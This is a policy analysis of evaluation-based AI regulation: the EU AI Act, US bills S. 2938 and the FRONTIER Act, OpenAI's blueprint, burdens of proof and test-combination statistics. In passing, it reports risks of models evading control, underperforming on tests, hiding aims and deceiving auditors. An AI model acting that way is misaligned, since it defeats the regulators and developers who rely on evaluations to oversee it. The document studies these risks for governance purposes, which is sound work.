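The EU's rules are the furthest along. The AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since August 2024, classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk". Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

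The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice. Developers can sign it or, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, match it in some other way. Under the code, a developer defines tiers for each risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer includes a safety margin in case testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or people improve the model later, and goes ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

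A capability result can therefore stop a release in the EU, but the developer chooses the threshold, the tests and the safety margin. This is close to how voluntary company frameworks work, except that a regulator can demand to see the reasoning and object to it. The margin is sensible because tests can understate what a model can do, but its size is hard to justify because the amount they understate varies so much between fields.

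The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also have independent experts run the evaluations, according to a passage from the Act's preamble quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

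*Article 93*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", but the article does not mention an evaluation here. The wording about evidence is therefore loosest for the most drastic requests, although a developer that challenged a recall in court would presumably ask what the Commission had found. Many cases may never reach the point of a request, because the AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer to reduce the risk itself.

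In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. According to a European Parliament summary, the regulation also made the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can therefore examine both a model and the chatbot through which most people use it, including the chatbot's safeguards.

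On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With so few staff, the office will probably have to rely on developers' own results for most models and test only those that worry it.

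### S. 2938

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would make federal testing compulsory without requiring a model to pass. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would create a Department of Energy programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nobody could deploy such a system, even as open source, without joining the programme and giving officials the materials they requested. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

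The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. But a developer that cooperated fully could then release its model, however bad the results were. The programme's immediate purpose is to inform Congress. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend permanent rules, which could include certification or licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

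There is a good case for this order. The department could give many models the same tests under the same conditions before anyone had to choose a threshold, and Congress would see how noisy the results were. The department's testers would also have unusually good access, because they could request materials including the model's weights, code and training data. With the weights, they could train a model on correct examples, the method that worked most reliably in the experiments on hidden abilities. The bill also calls for red teams that are as skilled as sophisticated attackers and whose techniques for defeating safeguards are at least as good as those expected in the real world.

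The incidents that the department would test for would be a poor basis for a pass mark if Congress later wanted one. They include weaponisation by a foreign adversary and significant damage to economic competition and labour markets, but no test before release could measure the economic damage. One definition of losing control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which almost every model sometimes does.

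S. 2938 could also unintentionally delay releases. It sets no deadline for completing a test and doesn't define what taking part involves. A developer that was waiting for officials to schedule a test, or answering repeated requests for documents, might not know whether it could legally release its model. A slow programme would then act as a legal barrier to release even though nobody had made a finding about the model.

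### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the House members behind the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. They took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as introduced on 23 July and pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Both H.R. 9925 and S. 2938 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

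The FRONTIER Act would also cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise this threshold but not lower it. That is an odd choice because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. A dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

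Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they set risk thresholds, test models against them and use the results to decide on release and internal use. They would have to comply with the framework or face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company's own thresholds would thus become legally binding, though the company could still change them. A material change would require a public justification within 30 days, and the new version would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. Depending on those requirements, this law would probably also have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

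An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its framework. The bill gives licensed "independent verification organizations" the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards, monitoring and governance kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

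"Acceptable" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Capability evaluations supply only part of what a verifier would need to judge this. A virology score is some evidence about the risk, but it doesn't give the probability of an attack or measure the model's value to hospitals or software companies. Two verifiers could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model was acceptable.

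To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods and how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the verifier assessed reached the acceptable level. An honest applicant might struggle to show this, because little is known about the detection rates of current tests. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This avoids naming a benchmark that will soon be too easy for models, but the Under Secretary would still have to judge whether the verifier's tests were valid.

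The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if technology has made its methods obsolete. Read strictly, this could leave the country without any verifiers, since even new tests can become too easy within months. A more workable reading is that a verifier loses its licence if it keeps using tests that are no longer informative. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on this. The bill does not specify what would happen to a verifier's earlier reports after its licence is revoked, or how quickly its clients would have to find a replacement.

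Other provisions give verifiers conflicting incentives. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This encourages verifiers to report doubts. But the developer picks its verifier and can switch to another, which discourages verifiers from reporting too many. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so licensing would have to be the main way of keeping them honest.

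An unfavourable report would not stop a release by itself. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The reports would also be six months apart, which is a long time when a model's abilities may double in four months. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if the verifier determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a new ability has emerged. Even so, a developer could release a much stronger model between reports without anyone's approval.

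### Emergency orders

If a verifier found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use with or without a referral. The risk would have to be present or impending, and involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute materially by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

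A capability score would rarely establish all of that. GPT-6 Astra could break into a hardened browser, but whether it posed an imminent risk depended on who could use it and how well its safeguards worked. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events. For instance, developers would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, but the Secretary could not issue an emergency order for that reason alone.

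The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. These limits would then apply:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Secretary sends the order to Congress | 3 days |
| Developer applies for a hearing | 10 days after receiving the order |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the application |
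| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after the developer receives it, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is earlier |
| Final order lapses | 90 days, renewable for up to 90 days at a time on a new finding |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days |

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination alone, without any technical assessment. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, but it requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding". This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any methods. A department that kept its methods secret, as the government has done with its hacking benchmark, could restrict a model for months without formally testing it.

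At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". The Secretary could choose the hearing officer. The developer could not go to court until the Secretary had issued a final order, except to raise constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge would ask whether the Secretary's reasoning was defensible, which is easier for the Secretary to show than that the model was dangerous.

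Commerce's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June suggests what the bill would change. The restrictions lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period, without a technical assessment or ordinary court review. But Anthropic would have known what it had to do to get the order lifted, and a hearing would have given it access to the government's evidence. Congress would have received the stated basis for the order within three days, instead of asking for it by letter.

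The government might also have had trouble showing that one working exploit posed a risk on the required scale. Anthropic's main argument was that eight other models could produce the same exploit, and the bill is unclear on whether that would count. Help with a weapon falls within the definition only if it is "not publicly available". A separate clause excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only if the source is not an AI model of this general type. A developer could cite the first clause in its favor, and the government could cite the second.

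The bill makes these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June action, because Commerce warned in its letter that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, and its lawyers could argue that it had acted on that concern instead. If Congress wants one process with hearings and deadlines, the bill may need to cover export controls explicitly.

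### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI proposed a federal law on evaluations in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess each model's abilities, safeguards and remaining risk, then recommend improvements, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish the findings along with its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

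The tests would not need to be nearly as reliable under this proposal as under a licensing system. If CAISI wrongly reported a danger, the developer could explain why it disagreed and release the model anyway, so a false positive would embarrass it and perhaps lose it some customers. But the developer could ignore a correct warning just as easily. OpenAI also says that companies should stay accountable for severe harms, and anyone who sued a company for releasing a model against CAISI's advice could use that advice as evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the blueprint states accountability as a single principle and leaves others to set the liability standard.

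The institute's main criticism of the evaluation requirement is that it "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI can complete two evaluations in that time. If three companies submit models on the same day, one of them can release its model without a completed evaluation, however dangerous the model is. A developer might also let the deadline pass by delaying CAISI's access to its model. A statute could reduce this second problem by starting the 30 days only when CAISI has everything it needs.

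OpenAI partly addresses this by asking that the requirement begin only when CAISI is ready, but it doesn't specify who would decide that. It also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology worries that Congress can override state laws immediately, while agreed tests, definitions and qualified assessors could take years to develop, leaving a period in which neither system works. The deadline itself is easier to defend, because without one an understaffed agency could hold up every new model by failing to review it, as S. 2938 might allow.

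Under the blueprint's one real evaluation-based restriction, federal agencies could not use frontier systems on government-owned devices unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Here too, OpenAI does not specify a result that the system must achieve. Eight days later, Anthropic published a proposal that goes further. The Institute for Security and Technology describes it as a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. Of all these approaches, Anthropic's depends most on the tests being accurate.

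### The texts compared

Under the EU Act, both bills and OpenAI's blueprint, a developer can release a model without first proving to an official that the model lacks a dangerous capability. When these texts do require proof, it is usually proof that someone followed a process, that a risk is acceptable or that an emergency exists.

| Text and status | Who tests | Who decides on release | What a result can trigger | Who must show what |
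|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force, enforceable against model developers since August 2026 | The developer; the AI Office and its experts can test too | The developer, unless the Commission intervenes | A decision by the developer not to proceed, or a Commission request to reduce the risk | The developer must justify its view that the risk is acceptable; the Commission needs "serious and substantiated concern" to request risk reduction after an evaluation |
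| S. 2938: introduced September 2025 | The Department of Energy | The developer, if it has taken part | A report, recommendations and advice to Congress | The developer must have taken part and supplied materials; nobody has to prove the model safe or dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, verification: introduced July 2026 | The developer; a licensed verifier assesses its risk management | The developer | Recommended corrections, or referral to the Commerce Secretary | The verifier must show that its methods are adequate and judge whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
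| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders: same bill | The Secretary, but only for a final order and only if relevant methods are public | The Commerce Secretary | Suspension or restriction of the model | The Secretary must show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order |
| OpenAI's blueprint: company proposal, June 2026 | CAISI | The developer | Published findings and recommended safeguards | The developer must explain its response; CAISI has no power to block that it would need to justify |

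## What standard of proof a regulator would need

The FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict a model on "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A workable law has to specify who bears the burden of proof (that is, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive), how strong the evidence must be, and how closely a court will review the decision. These choices are separate, so a legislature could make developers prove safety but accept fairly weak proof, or make officials prove danger but give courts little room to overturn their decisions.

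### US legal standards

| Standard | Who applies it | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Whoever decides the facts | Is the claim more likely true than not? |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Whoever decides the facts | Is the claim highly probable? |
| Substantial evidence | A court reviewing an agency's factual findings | Could a reasonable person have reached this finding from the record? |
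| Arbitrary-and-capricious review | A court reviewing an agency's decision | Did the agency consider the relevant factors and explain its choice rationally? |

Preponderance amounts to a probability above 50%. Courts give no figure for clear and convincing evidence, but lawyers often put it at around 75%.

An official deciding whether a model is dangerous would apply one of these two standards. A judge reviewing that decision would apply substantial-evidence or arbitrary-and-capricious review, and under either would not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. A judge who suspected that the official had misread a virology score would still uphold the decision if the official's reasoning was defensible. A developer's best chance to contest a test result is therefore usually at the agency.

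Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means and no longer have to defer to an agency's reading. Congress has told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license reactors in an "efficient" manner, and the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) warns that courts will now decide what "efficient" means. Courts would also decide what "adequate evidence" means in an AI statute.

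In nuclear licensing, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", a standard the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024) describes as the basis for all the agency's reactor licensing. A dispute over the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey shows how this standard relates to the others. The operator wanted to renew its licence for 20 years and planned to check part of the steel shell around the reactor with ultrasound every four years. Opponents argued that this was not often enough, because nobody was sure how fast the shell was corroding.

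In NRC (2007), a licensing board found that the operator had demonstrated reasonable assurance that the shell would keep its safety margin. The board later told the NRC's commissioners that the operator had proved the underlying facts by a preponderance of the evidence. A federal appeals court then refused to overturn the license renewal. The operator therefore bore the burden of establishing reasonable assurance, and had to prove the underlying facts by a preponderance of the evidence.

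An AI regulator setting a retesting schedule would face a similar argument about how fast models improve. But Oyster Creek's engineers could measure the steel's thickness and compare it with a required minimum. AI evaluators have no such direct measurement in biology, so "reasonable assurance" would leave far more to an official's judgment.

### What drug-style approval would require

Drug approval is probably the best-known example of a law that makes a product's release depend on tests. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier AI. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking an action, such as releasing a product, and uses the data to decide whether to allow it.

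The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A firm that can't sell a drug without a satisfactory trial will run the trial the way the regulator wants and do more testing than it would have chosen to. It also has reason to behave well, because its profits depend on the approval of drugs it is still developing. By this definition, S. 2938 is not approval regulation, because it requires tests but gives officials no veto over a developer that takes part. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't meet the definition either, because they gave officials a veto but required no tests.

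Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for drugs, and most of them fit AI poorly.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Identifiable firms | Each drug has a sponsor | A few large developers, but many companies that build on their models |
| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, and large samples | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
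| Visible testing | The regulator knows about the trials | Developers can keep tests private |
| Visible development | A new drug is hard to sell unnoticed | Large training runs use detectable amounts of computing power, but small modifications may not |

They think perhaps the greatest obstacle is that the risks can't be measured. A drug reviewer mostly knows where to look for harm and can estimate how often it occurs. An AI regulator may be able to list the possible harms but not estimate their probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The list may also be incomplete, because testers tend to study scenarios that somebody has already imagined. Financial regulators did the same before 2008, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

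Enforcement is the other main obstacle. US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners when Carpenter and Ezell wrote, while the EU's AI Office began enforcement with 36 people in its evaluation unit. Even drug regulators struggle to get all the evidence they ask for. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

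As Carpenter and Ezell say, none of this rules out requiring approval for AI models. The FDA's powers grew over decades. A 1906 law let federal officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but officials couldn't block new drugs until the 1930s, and firms didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. An AI regulator could likewise begin with registration, reporting and the power to withdraw models, then use what it learned to design an approval process. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harm might occur before the regulator had learned enough.

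Regulators could also borrow the idea of surrogate endpoints. In some fields, the FDA approves most new drugs based on their effect on a measurement, such as tumour growth, that researchers can observe sooner than deaths. A written virology test is a similar surrogate. But a surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome people care about, and the one reasonably large laboratory trial of AI assistance suggests that written tests predicted it poorly.

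### When to block a release

A regulator that had a probability of danger would still need to know how high it must be to justify blocking a release. The answer depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless model, and H the cost of wrongly releasing a dangerous one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and releasing has an expected cost of pH. Blocking is cheaper when:

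pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%, the same as a preponderance of the evidence. If H is nine times C, the cutoff is 10%, and if H is 99 times C, it is 1%. At a 1% cutoff, the regulator would block even a model that had passed the test in the earlier illustration, because it would have a 3.6% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss would be about 3.5C from releasing it and 0.96C from blocking it.

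In that illustration, a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing and a 44% chance if it failed. The test result changes the decision only if H is between about 1.3 and 27 times C. With a 1% cutoff, the regulator would block every model, whatever its result. For a pass to allow release at that cutoff, the test would have to detect about 92% of dangerous models instead of 70%. If detection depends on testers having the right threat, the right task and good enough elicitation, each condition would need about a 97% chance of being met.

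The rule has serious limits. Nobody can calculate H for a pandemic or p for a new model with any precision. A regulator who treated human extinction as an infinite harm would get a cutoff of zero and block every model, however remote the danger. Carpenter and Ezell warn against this kind of reasoning, arguing that a horrific imagined outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive response and that regulators should also consider how people would react to the danger.

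C is easy to underestimate too. It includes the developer's lost sales and the software flaws that defenders would have found with the model. C is lower for a temporary block than for a permanent ban, so a regulator can justify a temporary block at a lower probability of danger, provided that officials use the time to get better evidence. Publishing a model's weights raises H and so lowers the cutoff, while safeguards reduce H and raise it. If safeguards prevented 90% of the harm, H would fall from 99 times C to 9.9 times C, the cutoff would rise to about 9%, and the regulator could allow the release of the model that passed.

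A regulator does not always need an exact probability. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under each credible reading of the evidence. If experts' estimates of p ran from 2% to 20% and the cutoff was 1%, the regulator would block the model whichever estimate it used. If they ran from 0.2% to 5%, they would fall on both sides of the cutoff, and the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof.

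### Should developers prove safety, or officials prove danger?

People who favour strict rules often want developers to show that their models are safe, while those who favour lighter rules want the government to show that a model is dangerous. The table applies both positions to the illustrative probabilities, first with a preponderance standard and then with the 1% cutoff. The last column assumes a test with few false alarms, such as one that requires a working cyberattack.

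| What someone must show | Untested model (10% chance of danger) | Passed (3.6%) | Failed (44%) | Failed a test with few false alarms (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: the model is probably harmless | Release | Release | Release | Block |
| Government: the model is probably dangerous | Release | Release | Release | Block |
| Developer: the chance of danger is below 1% | Block | Block | Block | Block |
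| Government: the chance of danger is above 1% | Block | Block | Block | Block |

If both sides agree on the probability that a model is dangerous, the outcome depends on what has to be proved, and moving the burden of proof changes nothing. A law that made developers show that their models were "probably harmless" would let them release an untested model with a 10% chance of being dangerous. A law that made officials show that a model was probably dangerous would stop them from blocking one that had failed the ordinary test. This second law would work better in cybersecurity, where a working attack is strong evidence of danger, than in biology.

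The two sides will rarely agree on the probability because the tests are too immature to produce one, so the burden of proof can decide the case. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain this using hypothesis testing. A statistician begins with a null hypothesis and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough, but failing to reject it does not confirm it. The auditor has the burden if the null hypothesis is that an AI system complies with the law, and the developer has it if the null hypothesis is that the system does not comply.

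A New York City law on software used in hiring illustrates the danger of leaving the null hypothesis open. The law requires "statistically significant" audits for bias but doesn't specify which assumption the audits should test. If auditors start by assuming that the software is fair, no amount of data can give them a statistically significant finding that it is fair. Employers would also have an incentive to hand over as little data as possible.

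Active Site's laboratory trial would lead to opposite decisions under the two burdens of proof. Its interval for the ratio of completion rates, 0.24 to 2.62, includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling). The models could therefore be released if officials had to show that AI helped novices, but not if developers had to show that AI did not double the completion rate. A much larger trial with an interval of, say, 0.8 to 1.3 would allow release under either rule.

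The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. If officials must prove danger, a developer gains by testing less. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that proposals to put the burden on developers share the reasoning that developers know more about their models than regulators do, so they should bear the risk of failing to show compliance. That is a good argument for making developers produce the evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence reliable, since a developer that needs to pass has reason to choose easy tests.

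US constitutional law may limit Congress's power to require licences for AI models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to find that free-speech protection covers the development of language models or their outputs, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on this. If they do, a licensing scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify any refusal. Courts would not require these protections if they saw the scheme as regulating speech regardless of its content, but Mark and Scher think some safety tests might not qualify because they examine what a model writes.

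A law could therefore divide the burden of proof. The developer would have to supply specified evidence before releasing the model. To refuse a release after that, the regulator would have to show that the evidence left the chance of danger above the cutoff. This would spare officials from having to prove that the model was probably dangerous, and the developer from having to prove that it was not. Since nobody can measure the chance precisely, the statute would probably have to express the cutoff in words, as the EU does with "serious and substantiated concern".

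### Minimum conditions for usable results

Whoever has the burden of proof, both sides need results they can check. At a minimum, they need a threshold set in advance, documented elicitation, error estimates, replication, independent testers and a route of appeal. Doing well on one of these does not make up for failing another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* similarly warns against averaging different kinds of evidence into a single risk score, because the average can hide a serious weakness.

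The threshold and scoring rule need to be set before the test. Otherwise, the developer or the regulator could choose them after seeing the result. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, which shows how much that choice could change the outcome. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under this standard, developers would state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote this down beforehand.

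If evaluators document how they tried to draw out a model's capabilities, a regulator can judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators record every setting they try and why they kept or dropped it. It also recommends that they improve their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test.

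Scoring a model only on questions held back from prompt development prevents testers from tuning their prompts to those questions, which would make the model look more capable than it is. But it leaves few questions to score when a test is small. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set has 60 questions, so evaluators following the suggestion would report results on about 15. If a model got nine of them right, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 36% to 80%. The guidance describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a law that made them compulsory would also have to require larger tests.

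A regulator can use error estimates to apply the burden of proof to a score. If the developer has to show that its model is below a threshold, the top of the score's error interval should be below it, and if officials have to show that the model is above the threshold, the bottom of the interval should be above it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published a statistical method for estimating this error in February 2026. In tests on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, NIST found that the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

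Replication can catch some of the mistakes that error estimates miss. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions. According to the paper, testing a model's behaviour is often adequate for checking narrow limits on capability, but not for showing that a model has no hidden aims. A second team needs the exact version of the model, the code and the complete records, all of which the International Network tells evaluators to keep. It should also try its own prompts, since reusing the first team's prompts would repeat their mistakes.

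The second team should not depend on the developer for its conclusions or future contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors design their studies differently because the field lacks technical standards, so a developer might pass with one assessor and fail with another. Where test details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body and publishing that body's statement about the tests.

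An appeal gives the developer a chance to correct a faulty result before losing a launch. The developer would need the records and the reasons for the decision, and a second team could rerun the disputed part of the test. Careful testing conflicts with a prompt deadline, however. If a full evaluation takes 20 business days, repeating all of it could double the delay, so a law might let officials keep blocking the release for a short time while the second team works.

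### What the published standards cover

Standards bodies have made the most progress on automated tests, the cheapest kind. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's July guidance also focuses on automated tests. It leaves out red-teaming, expert assessment, trials with human participants and the interpretation of results, and it covers AI agents only in part. A regulator could use the guidance to check whether testers ran a question set properly, but not to decide what score should stop a release.

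Other work is broader but less specific. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers human trials as well as benchmarks. Its suggestions aim at internal validity (whether the study supports its conclusion), external validity (whether the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility, and the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to demonstrate all three. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of any AI system. That flexibility helps companies but makes the framework a poor basis for a common pass mark. NIST is also starting to test models on questions their developers have never seen, although the programme will begin with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

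Published guidance doesn't guarantee that developers follow good practice. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

Meeting every condition for every model would be expensive, and EU law requires the burden on developers to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. In cybersecurity, a regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the code containing a planted flaw. If the testers elicited its ability properly, a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed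 in a real attack. Success would lead to more realistic tests, such as CyberGym. Mougan, Morlock and several of their co-authors work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

They also point out that EU courts leave regulators some discretion over complex technical assessments, so the AI Office would have some freedom to decide when to move to the next stage. The savings would come mainly from weaker models, because frontier models already do too well on many quick tests for a regulator to stop testing at that stage.

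## Whether evaluations should decide alone or with other evidence

A regulator who doubts a test result can ask for another test or a different kind of evidence. Either helps only if it can be right when the first test is wrong.

### Adding a second test

The hypothetical test used earlier detects 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, so if one model in ten is dangerous, a model that passes has a 3.6% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a second team runs its own, equally accurate test, and failing either test blocks the model. A dangerous model then gets through only if both tests miss it, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the pair detects 91%. But a harmless model passes both only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so false alarms rise to 19%. Out of 1,000 models, 9 dangerous and 729 harmless ones pass both tests, so a model that passes both has a 1.2% chance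 of being dangerous.

| Blocking rule | Dangerous models blocked | Harmless models blocked | Chance of danger if released | Chance of danger if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail one test | 70% | 10% | 3.6% | 44% |
| Fail either of two independent tests | 91% | 19% | 1.2% | 35% |
| Fail any of three independent tests | 97% | 27% | 0.4% | 29% |
| Fail both of two independent tests | 49% | 1% | 5.4% | 84% |
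| Fail either of two tests that make the same errors | 70% | 10% | 3.6% | 44% |

The last row is the most worrying case. If the second team uses the same prompts and proxy tasks, it will mostly miss the same models, and its test will add little or nothing. Real tests will usually fall somewhere in between. If the second test caught only 10 of the 30 dangerous models that the first missed, a model that passed both would have about a 2.7% chance of being dangerous.

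A regulator who wants evidence with independent errors should therefore use evidence from different methods. A laboratory trial with novices is a better check on the results of a virology quiz than a second virology quiz. Evidence that doesn't come from capability tests may be better still, although each kind misses some things too.

### Training compute

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, appeals to legislators because developers know it before testing starts and a model can't lower it by underperforming on tests. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both set their coverage threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that threshold (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

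Many of them used much less. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that, according to a clarification on Twitter, the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, says the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. The bills could therefore cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss the ones just behind them. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score on the Cybench hacking puzzles, is among the models below the threshold.

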